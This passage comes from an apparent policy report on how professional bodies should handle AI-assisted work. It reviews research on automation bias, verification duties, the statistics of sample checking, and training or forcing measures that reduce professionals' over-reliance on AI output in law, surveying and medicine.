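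The main experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias dates from 2000. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students track a target and monitor gauges in simulated flight tasks on a computer. An automated aid alerted them when something needed a response, but it was sometimes wrong. Students made an error of omission if they missed an event the aid failed to report, and an error of commission if they followed a prompt that the gauges contradicted.

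The researchers told some students that they would afterwards have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or their tracking, depending on their group. Another group did not have to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for response time or tracking did not have this benefit.

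That difference matters for professional firms, which often hold people accountable for speed without meaning to. A tax firm may tell its staff that they are responsible for every figure, then review them each month on the number of returns they complete. If staff respond as the students did, the monthly review could cancel much of the benefit of making them responsible. A guideline can't set a firm's targets, but it can require any target for AI-assisted work to count errors as well as output.

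The students' results may not carry over to professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, 1998), an earlier experiment with airline pilots, found that telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt more accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. One explanation is that professionals are already so accountable that an extra statement adds little. Rollo, for example, didn't read the cases even though his signature certified the brief to the court.

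The interview in the student experiment was also certain to happen and followed immediately, whereas a complaint against a professional may take years and will probably never come. Having a colleague ask on Friday how you checked that week's AI summaries is closer to what the researchers tested than a disciplinary rule is.

No published experiment appears to have repeated this test with professionals using current AI tools. Researchers could easily do so by reusing the design of the dermatology experiment, in which physicians faced no consequences for being wrong, and telling a random half of the participants that a senior colleague would review their reasons afterwards. They would need to report the adoption rate as well as the resistance rate, because people who fear blame might protect themselves by rejecting good advice.

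### Blame without control

Responsibility clauses can put the blame on someone who had little control over what went wrong. Elish (2019) gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led the operators to think that a stuck-open valve had closed, yet much of the blame fell on them.

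In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. These policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe while moving responsibility to front-line staff. He wants institutions to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

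The experiments on physicians support this objection. If about a third of physicians who had the right answer give it up when the tool is wrong, a hospital that installs such a tool can predict that some of its doctors will do the same. Disciplining the one who gets caught won't change that rate, and the hospital may then believe it has dealt with the problem.

The reply is that professionals usually have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did. They can look up a case, reopen a lease or refuse to sign, and clients pay them partly to do so. Someone also has to answer to the client, and the AI system can't. This is convincing in *Leiske*, where Rollo chose the tool himself and had a second chance to read the cases after the other side pointed out the errors. It is much less convincing for a junior doctor who has to rush through AI-drafted messages in software the hospital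 chose.

It is fair to blame someone for an error in work done with AI only if they had enough time to check the work, the authority to change or stop it, and the information needed to spot the error. Courts take some account of this. In a Delaware federal case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute, though he still took responsibility for its errors. Lack of time can't be a complete excuse, since a professional can refuse to sign, but it is a good reason to look at whoever caused the delay.

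Authority mattered in *Lexos*, where the judge admonished the most junior lawyer at his firm but didn't fine him, because his supervisors had neither expected nor instructed him to check the substance. For high-risk uses, ICMCI says a qualified person must have the "practical ability" to override the system or shut it down. The word "practical" is important because a trainee who is formally allowed to overrule the firm's new software may not feel free to do so in front of the partner who bought it.

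Existing guidelines do least to ensure that reviewers have the information they need to check AI work. A reviewer who sees only an AI summary of a patient's history, with no links to the original notes, can accept responsibility for the summary but can't check it without starting again. The same is true of someone who receives an agent's finished report without a record of which documents the agent opened. The firm chooses the tool, so it should have to supply that information.

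These conditions can go into the responsibility clause itself:

The member who signs or delivers work is responsible for it, whether or not AI helped produce it. The firm must give that member enough time to check the work, the authority to change or withhold it, and access to the sources the AI system used. A member who lacks any of these must say so in writing before signing, and the firm must then provide what is missing or withhold the work. A member who learns of a material error must promptly tell everyone relying on the work, and someone else must check the correction.

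The written warning protects juniors and stops people from inventing a shortage of time after a complaint. If the firm releases the work anyway, a disciplinary panel will have a dated note showing who knew about the problem. The clause will work only if members can give the warning safely, so the body should treat retaliation as misconduct by the manager responsible. Under ICMCI's code, firms are already expected to have a way for people to raise concerns about AI. A sole practitioner has nobody to warn, so for them the clause means turning down work they don't have time to check.

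## How much checking to require

A guideline should tell professionals what to compare AI output with and what to look for. Verification means checking the output against a source independent of the AI system, but the work involved varies widely. A lawyer can search for a case name in a minute, while reading the whole judgment and looking for later decisions that contradict it can take a morning. If the guideline doesn't specify which check is required, a busy professional will usually choose the quicker one.

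### Three ways to write the duty

California's ethics committee took the strictest approach in March 2026. Under its draft comment, which LawSites quotes, a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any output used for a client. This wording's main strength is that nobody could argue a particular output was exempt.

Lawyers could hardly obey the rule when they use AI agents. Stephens argues that a strict reading would remove the efficiency that makes agents worth using. If most members of a profession break a rule, the regulator will probably enforce it only against those whose work turns out to contain an error, and the others will learn nothing about how much checking is enough.

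The committee removed the duty to verify every output from its June draft, but the State Bar of California's advisory *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

The ABA's Opinion 512 lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when using a tool designed for legal practice or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if past experience with the tool gives good reason to rely on it. Mississippi's bar copied the passage into its own opinion. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance "wrong".

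The criticism is right that the task can be a good reason to check less. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments will research the promising ones anyway, so a bad suggestion does little harm. Familiarity with the tool is a much weaker reason, because a run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Even a tool that gets 9.5% of its answers wrong has about a one in twenty chance of getting 30 in a row right.

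RICS requires surveyors to decide whether each material output is reliable and to write the decision down, but it doesn't set a fixed amount of checking. Surveyors must base this decision on their professional judgement, which RICS defines as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism. When AI produces outputs automatically or in high volume, Pullinger and Rowlands let firms check a random selection of outputs (a dip sample), although firms remain accountable for every output. The standard gives no number for "high volume", so two surveyors with forty lease summaries each could reasonably disagree about whether they need forty written decisions.

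### The reliability record

Each written decision must cover five things:

- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, including the data behind the output
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could lessen it
- the effect on overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose

An invented record for one lease in a shopping centre, ending with the named surveyor whom RICS requires, might look like this:

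| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and purpose | AI summary of the lease of Unit 14, for valuing the centre |
| Assumptions | The scan is complete, and no later deed has changed the lease |
| Concern 1, with reason | The summary lists no break clause, but in our trial the tool missed clauses in schedules, and this lease has three |
| Could anything lessen it? | Yes: search for termination rights and read the schedules |
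| Concern 2, with reason | The supplier has not told us what kinds of lease are in its training data, so the tool may handle shop leases badly |
| Could anything lessen it? | Partly: compare the rent, dates and repair duties with the lease |
| What I checked and found | I read the schedules and found that the tenant can leave in 2029. The rent, dates and repair duties match clauses 3, 4 and 9 |
| Effect and conclusion | We can use the summary in the valuation after adding the break right |
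| Responsible surveyor | Name, qualification and date |

RICS doesn't require the row headed "What I checked and found". Its list covers whether anything *could* lessen a concern, but not whether anyone did it, so a surveyor could complete every required item without opening the lease. In this example, the surveyor would have valued the unit without knowing the tenant could leave. A professional body that adopts the RICS list should add this row.

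### Four checks and what they miss

Checking a source involves at least four questions, and each one catches errors that the previous one misses.

| Check | In a legal brief | In figures taken from invoices | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can I find this case in a reliable database? | Is there an invoice with this number? | The quotation or amount |
| Exactness | Do the quoted words appear in the judgment? | Does the amount match the invoice? | The use made of it |
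| Support | Did the court decide what the brief claims? | Does the invoice belong to this client, year and account? | Something important is missing |
| Completeness | Has a later case overruled it, or does another contradict it? | Does the list leave out any invoices? | Whatever the reviewer also failed to find |

Most of these errors have already appeared in court. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis plans to label four kinds of hallucination when judges mention them in their decisions: an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, an invented quotation from a real case, and an invented holding (the point a court decided) attributed to a real case. Lexis has no category for omissions. An existence check quickly exposes an invented citation, but it exposes an invented name on a real citation only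 if the reviewer compares the names as well as the numbers. Reviewers need an exactness check to find invented quotations and a support check to find invented holdings.

Even checking that a case exists has failed at times. When Judge Castel attached the text of the fake "Varghese" case to his decision in *Mata*, the respected legal databases Lexis and Westlaw initially added it as if it were real, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days, but a lawyer who looked up the case before then could have found it.

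Rules for lawyers differ in which checks they require. Since June 2026, New York's courts have required lawyers who use AI to ensure that their papers contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material", as the New York State Bar Association reports. Lawyers can meet most of that requirement by confirming that the sources they cite exist. California's draft comment on candour also covers authorities that are "misstated, or taken out of context" (State Bar of California). Lawyers can find those errors only by reading the authorities.

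California's new statute requires "reasonable steps" to verify AI output. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, quoted by Carolino, think these may include confirming that a cited authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. Confirming that a case is still good law is the easiest part of a completeness check, since legal databases list the later decisions that cite it. The lawyers also note that the statute's separate rule for court filings covers every citation, including those from a paralegal or an old brief.

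Software can confirm in seconds that a case exists and check quotations almost as fast, because both tasks only involve matching text. Deciding whether a judgment supports an argument requires understanding both. Suppose a draft contains six invented cases and four real ones that it misdescribes. The software removes the six invented cases and marks the other four as verified. The draft is much better, but the reviewer has less reason to be suspicious of what remains, and the real citations may make the false claims more convincing, as they apparently did for the physicians who used CORA.

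Research tools that retrieve real documents before answering also hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues, whose 2025 article UNC Law Library cites, found that such tools did so 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may well do better, but professionals would still need to read the source. A second AI system can help by flagging doubtful claims, but its agreement should not count as verification, because two systems can misread a judgment in the same way.

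### How large a dip sample should be

RICS requires random dip samples "at regular intervals", but it doesn't specify a sample size or say what to do when a sample reveals an error. A firm can work out the sample size from the error rate it wants to detect.

Suppose an AI system has extracted the rent from several thousand leases and got 2% of them wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen figure is correct is 0.98, and the chance that 30 are all correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

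1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45, or 45%

A firm that checked 30 figures would find no errors more than half the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to check 149.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 65% of them, the probability that a check reveals an error is 0.02 × 0.65, or 0.013, and the firm needs about 229 checks.

| Figures checked | Chance of finding an error if the reviewer notices all of them | Chance if the reviewer notices 65% |
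|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 32% |
| 149 | 95% | 86% |
| 229 | 99% | 95% |

The 65% is the physicians' resistance rate in the dermatology experiment, rounded up. Noticing an error in a list of rents is a different task, so the figure is only a placeholder until a firm measures its own reviewers' rate.

The calculation also assumes that the batch is large, that the firm picks figures at random from all of it, and that the reviewer never marks a correct figure as wrong. Smaller batches need somewhat fewer checks. If 8 of 400 figures are wrong, a reviewer who notices every error has to check 124 figures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

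Checking every figure in a few files can be less informative than checking the same number of figures chosen individually. If the system misreads a lease, it may get all fifteen figures from that lease wrong. A firm that checks every figure in ten leases makes 150 checks, but it may learn little more than if it had checked one figure in each lease.

A more accurate tool requires a larger sample. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who catches every error would need 598 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Firms can spread the checks over time, since 30 a week makes 150 in five weeks, but they should restart the count whenever the supplier updates the system.

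A dip sample also leaves most of the errors in place. In a batch of 1,000 figures with 20 errors, a reviewer who checks 229 and notices 65% of the errors will find about three on average, and the other 17 will go to the client. That may be acceptable when the client wants the approximate value of a large portfolio, but not for a thousand discharge letters, where each error reaches a different patient. A guideline should therefore allow sampling only where a single missed error would do little harm. When a sample reveals an error, the firm should find the cause and check every output that the same cause could have affected.

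### Whether checking cancels the gain

Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to research and write a memo without AI. With AI, the draft takes 30 minutes and has 20 citations. The lawyer then needs nine minutes per citation to check that the case exists, contains the quoted text and supports the point. The checks take three hours, bringing the total to three and a half hours and saving the lawyer 30 minutes.

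The result is sensitive to small changes. At ten and a half minutes per citation, the saving disappears. If the lawyer also spends an hour looking for important cases that the draft left out, the memo takes half an hour longer with AI than without it. But a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists, at a minute each, finishes in 50 minutes. In this example, that careless lawyer saves more than three hours and will often not be caught, while a careful one gains almost nothing from AI.

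Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI's net value in legal work is often negligible. Lawyers must not mislead the court, so the more time AI saves them, the more they need to check its output by hand. Yuvaraj concludes more strongly, in a passage quoted by Above the Law, that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's net value to legal practice. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the idea a hypothesis, which is a fairer description because the argument rests on lawyers' duties and court cases, not on measurements of time.

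A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects to the lack of timing data. It also points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and even partners' drafts, and argues that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. Another lawyer responds in a comment that traditional research at least finds real cases, whereas it can take a long time to confirm that an invented case doesn't exist. The commenter adds that lawyers have to look for what the AI left out.

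The point about existing checks matters most, because the paradox depends on who would otherwise do the work. If a junior writes the memo by hand in four hours and a partner spends three hours checking it, the firm spends seven hours. If the firm replaces the junior's draft with an AI draft and keeps the partner's full check, the total falls to three and a half hours. A sole practitioner who would have read the cases while writing saves only half an hour.

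*AI and the law* (2024) cites a 2023 study, now dated, in which generative AI raised the speed of legal tasks by 12% to 32%. That would save between 26 and 58 minutes on a four-hour task. If the task were a memo with 20 citations, three extra minutes of checking per citation would take an hour and cancel even the larger saving. AI tools have become much better at drafting since 2023, but lawyers still take as long to read the judgments they need to check.

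Yuvaraj's argument is therefore plausible when one person does all of the work and it depends on many sources, but weak when people can check the work faster than they can produce it. An accountant can confirm in seconds that AI-sorted expenses add up to the bank total, although that won't show whether each expense is in the right category. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which need little checking, from core legal work, which needs a lot.

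Firms are unlikely to give up AI just because careful checking uses up the gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI will keep making work cheaper to produce, while checking will become more expensive because it depends on scarce experts. As a result, it predicts, firms will use work before anyone has verified it. This prediction is more worrying than Yuvaraj's and fits the example better, since the careless lawyer has the most to gain.

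How professionals charge affects this incentive. California lets lawyers bill for the time they spend reviewing AI output. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State Bar Association has told its members not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool. A lawyer who charges by the hour can recover the cost of checking, but under a fixed fee every extra check reduces the firm's profit. A guideline could require firms to include estimated checking time when they set a fixed fee for AI-assisted work.

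### A clause that names the checks

The following clause is closest to the ABA's approach because the amount of checking depends on the task. However, the clause specifies the checks and doesn't allow less checking when the tool is familiar.

> Before relying on AI output in a material way, the member must compare it with a source independent of the AI system. The member must confirm that each cited source exists, that it supports the claim, and that quotations and figures match it. If an omission could change the advice, the member must also search for what the output left out. A firm may check a random sample instead if a single missed error would do little harm. It must decide in advance what error rate the sample should detect, and check more widely if it finds an error. The record must include what the member checked, the source they used, and what they found.

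The clause covers only material uses, so nobody has to verify an email about a meeting. It also works for an agent's finished report, because the member can check its claims against the original documents without retracing three hundred steps. But checking the report doesn't cover actions the agent took along the way, such as emailing a tenant. For such cases, Morris suggests a broader test, under which the lawyer must be able to explain and defend every material decision and external action that AI helped to produce.

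The duty to search for omissions takes the most work and is the hardest to enforce, because nobody can prove that a search was complete. The record helps by showing where the member looked. If a surveyor wrote "read all three schedules", for example, a colleague can test that statement.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

All these clauses are based on the assumption that human review makes the work more accurate. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that challenges this assumption in medicine. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps, as a doctor would. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how a simulated panel of experts decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revises its theories as results arrive.

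MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

If a physician has to judge each of these diagnoses and can overrule the system, the final answers may be worse than the system's own. When the system is right in 83 cases out of 100, a reviewer who overturns 1% of the correct diagnoses has to correct about 5% of the wrong ones to match the system's accuracy.

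The dermatology experiment shows how hard that can be. The physicians' final answers were wrong in 10.4% of the decisions where the tool was right, and right in 33.7% of those where it was wrong. Because the tool was right seven times as often as it was wrong, their answers were less accurate overall than the tool's. If doctors reviewed MAI-DxO's answers to complex cases with the same two rates, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 80%. The fall could be larger, since physicians solve only 36% of these cases themselves and may correct few of the system's mistakes.

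One reply is that the cases were simulated. The study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. It also compared the system with individual physicians, although a hospital would usually bring in specialists for such difficult cases. Looking things up raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so asking a colleague might have raised it further. Real patients can also give vague or misleading histories, and a doctor in the room may notice something that never reaches the system.

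This reply justifies caution, but it is weaker than it was a year ago. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, published in *Science* in April, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The study included real patients' cases from a Boston emergency department, and the researchers graded the diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission to hospital. The model still wasn't treating anyone, since these patients had already been treated, but the cases weren't written as puzzles.

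Another reply is that journals publish cases because they are unusual, but this can't explain most of the system's advantage. Its lead was 33 points on the more typical emergency cases, which is smaller than the 47 on the journal cases but still large. The choice of unusual cases remains a fair objection to the 83%, because a system that excels at rare diseases might also suspect them in patients with ordinary complaints and order unnecessary tests.

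Somebody has to answer to the patient, but a physician can take responsibility for the decision to rely on a system without redoing every diagnosis. RICS already accepts this for high-volume work, where the firm remains accountable for outputs that no surveyor has examined individually.

Accuracy scores also treat all errors as equal. A reviewer who overturns three correct diagnoses of minor conditions and catches one missed heart attack lowers the score but may save a life. Medical bodies should therefore keep human review for now, and focus it on what a doctor can realistically add. The doctor should confirm that the system has the right patient's history, allergies and test results, and check urgently for any dangerous condition that the diagnosis would leave untreated. Before overruling the system on a task where it is known to be more accurate than doctors, the doctor should either identify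 a fact that it lacked or misread, or ask a specialist. A vague feeling that the diagnosis is wrong would justify investigating further, but not replacing it.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study should show whether the system or the physicians are more accurate in a hospital. To find out whether mandatory review helps, the researchers would also need a group of physicians who see the system's diagnosis and can change it.

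## Training and working methods that reduce over-reliance

Nobody has yet found a training course or way of working that reliably stops professionals from accepting wrong AI output. Several measures have reduced this problem in at least one experiment, usually modestly, but others that sound just as sensible have failed. Guidelines rely most on training, but there is almost no direct evidence that it works.

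### What the training trials tested

A requirement for yearly training, such as RICS's, is easy to audit with attendance lists, but these don't show whether anyone got better at noticing wrong output.

The trial that seems to best support training took place in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult an AI model as well as ordinary references scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with ordinary references alone. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

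The paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but the trial didn't test the effect of education. Its public registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, states that every participant would complete at least 10 hours of training. A computer then randomly assigned access to ChatGPT. The 27.5-point difference therefore measures the effect of access among trained physicians, and untrained physicians might have gained just as much.

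Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4 alone in a trial that didn't require such a course. Physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The lack of training may not explain this small difference, because physicians who start at 74% have much less to gain than physicians who start at 43%. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one reason for their result, though *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they never tested this.

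Neither trial planted wrong advice, so neither measured over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did, but it had no untrained group. The trained physicians in the access trial scored 11.5 points below the AI working alone, so they evidently left some good advice unused. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise who receives it and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong AI output.

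In the meantime, a guideline can specify a practical exercise instead of a number of training hours. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. A surveyors' body could adapt the format using lease summaries, some of which omit a break clause. For a firm of 500 surveyors, ten hours of training each would take 5,000 working hours, while a one-hour exercise would take 500.

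Firms should be careful about using such exercises to pass or fail individuals. If each surveyor sees ten wrong summaries and must catch eight, someone who catches 65% of errors in the long run will still pass about one time in four by luck. The combined results of fifty surveyors are much more informative, and the firm can use them to see which kinds of error its people miss.

### Whether to form a view before seeing the AI's answer

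ICMCI's advice to form an independent view depends on people noticing when the AI disagrees with the answer they already have. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 American physicians who used a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then revised or kept them.

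| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Cases in which the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses (sample of 58) | 3% | 48% |

Both groups scored higher than the 75% that the physician-first group scored in its first answers, without AI. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

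These results do not favour forming a view first, but they come from a setting where deferring to the AI usually helped. The AI's own answers averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether a prior view protects people when the AI is wrong, though it suggests that any protection is limited. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians in the second group improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The dermatologists who gave up a third of their right answers had also committed to answers first.

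Everett and colleagues gave participants only a short demonstration, yet both groups gained more from AI than Goh and colleagues' physicians did on the same cases. This may be due to the design of Everett's tool, which compared the physician's reasoning with its own and listed where they disagreed. But more of Everett's physicians had used generative AI before, so it is unclear from this comparison whether design or experience mattered more.

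Other research on order is no more conclusive. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies in health care found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when clinicians and the AI worked one after the other. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed first and residents used the AI throughout, so differences between the two groups may reflect experience as much as order.

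The last row of the table shows that the AI often repeated answers physicians had pasted in, even though it was instructed to reason independently. Such repetition does not independently confirm a physician's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the effect in 61 published cases with 21 versions of eight AI models. When they added the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included that diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

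Professionals should therefore write down their own view where the AI can't see it, give the AI only the facts, and then compare the two answers. If they have already revealed their view, saying that they are unsure helps. Lopez and colleagues found that explicit signs of uncertainty restored the lost accuracy in the three models on which they tested this.

Forming a view before consulting the AI suits a diagnosis, a valuation or a decision to settle. For a summary of forty leases, though, reading them all first would use up the time the AI saves. A surveyor could instead list in advance what to check in each lease, such as break clauses and rent reviews, and then look for those points in the originals.

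### Steps that force people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues trace the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in an influential experiment published in 2021.

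In the experiment, 199 online participants had to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestions immediately, while others saw them only after choosing an ingredient, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers followed it under the ordinary display and 48% did under the forcing steps. The share of right answers rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Forcing did not reduce overall accuracy, and the three steps worked about equally well. A 30-second wait may therefore be an easy substitute for writing down a first answer, although the comparison could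 have missed a moderate difference.

The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition, and guidelines have to work for such people too.

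Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps on tasks closer to an AI agent's work. Their 214 online participants reviewed the AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the paper recommends this prompt. But the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group with no prompt, which is the comparison a firm would care about. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the no-prompt group to give accurate feedback. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as most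 helpful, though it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Firms that choose a prompt based on staff preference could easily choose one that doesn't work.

Firms have enough evidence to try asking staff to pause on important decisions, or to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, but not enough to require a particular prompt on every output. People would probably learn to click through a prompt that appeared fifty times a day.

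### When explanations help

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize bad AI recommendations. Clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

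Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from baseline when they used a standard AI model with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Explanations did not undo the harm. To avoid the error, a clinician would have had to recognise from the explanation that the model was relying on something irrelevant, and then work out the diagnosis again without the model.

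Across five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An accountant can check an answer in seconds if the explanation is "invoice 417, line 3". But if the explanation is that a tax position is "consistent with the overall purpose of the legislation", the accountant has as much research to do as before.

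Explanations can also improve average accuracy without making people better at resisting errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI and by 7.2% compared with AI answers without explanations. But those averages mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the AI's diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

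Some explanations of AI predictions make little difference. In one study in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

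A guideline should call for AI explanations that point to something the reader can check quickly, such as a page, a clause or a laboratory result. Before buying a tool, firms can test whether its explanations make checking faster by timing how long staff take to confirm ten answers with explanations and ten without.

### Warnings and confidence displays

General warnings are easy to add, which probably explains why guidelines contain so many of them. Everett and colleagues reminded their physicians that the AI could make errors and encouraged them to challenge it, but some still replaced good answers with worse ones. Since every physician received the reminder, its effect can't be measured. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a more specific warning, which told people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. It worked no better than showing the AI's suggestion and explanation alone.

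The wording of an AI system's answers may affect how much people rely on them. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and concluded that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", help to reduce over-reliance, as do the system's criticisms of its own answers.

The most promising result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each case. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

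The researchers averaged the ratings of three AI models from different families, so the display did not depend on a single model's judgement. This probably makes it more useful than one model's confidence in its own answer. However, the firm has to pay for the ratings and may have to send the client's information to several suppliers. The models could also make the same mistake, so that the display shows a green light for a wrong answer. A guideline could encourage the use of such displays to direct attention to doubtful output, while making clear that a green light doesn't replace verification.

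Uncertain AI advice can make professionals perform worse. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, largely because they gave good advice too little weight, and uncertain recommendations worsened their performance. Rajpurkar proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about and showing its advice to clinicians only when the clinicians are unsure. The first part would remove the human reviewer, so a professional body would need strong evidence that the AI's confidence is justified before accepting that change.

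### Planted errors

Ghosh and colleagues planted errors to measure over-reliance, as Qazi and colleagues did in two of their trials. There appears to be no good evidence that planting errors also reduces over-reliance in professional work. It plausibly could, because people who know that some summaries contain deliberate mistakes have a reason to look for them. But they might also become too suspicious and reject good output.

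Even without that evidence, planted errors help a firm measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, because it knows how many it planted. The firm should plant them in copies of finished work, since a reviewer who misses one in a live file may send it to a client. The main drawback is that planting errors takes the time of someone experienced enough to invent believable ones.

### Whether routine AI use erodes skill

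All these measures depend on professionals who can still do the work themselves. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at how the doctors performed afterwards when the system was switched off.

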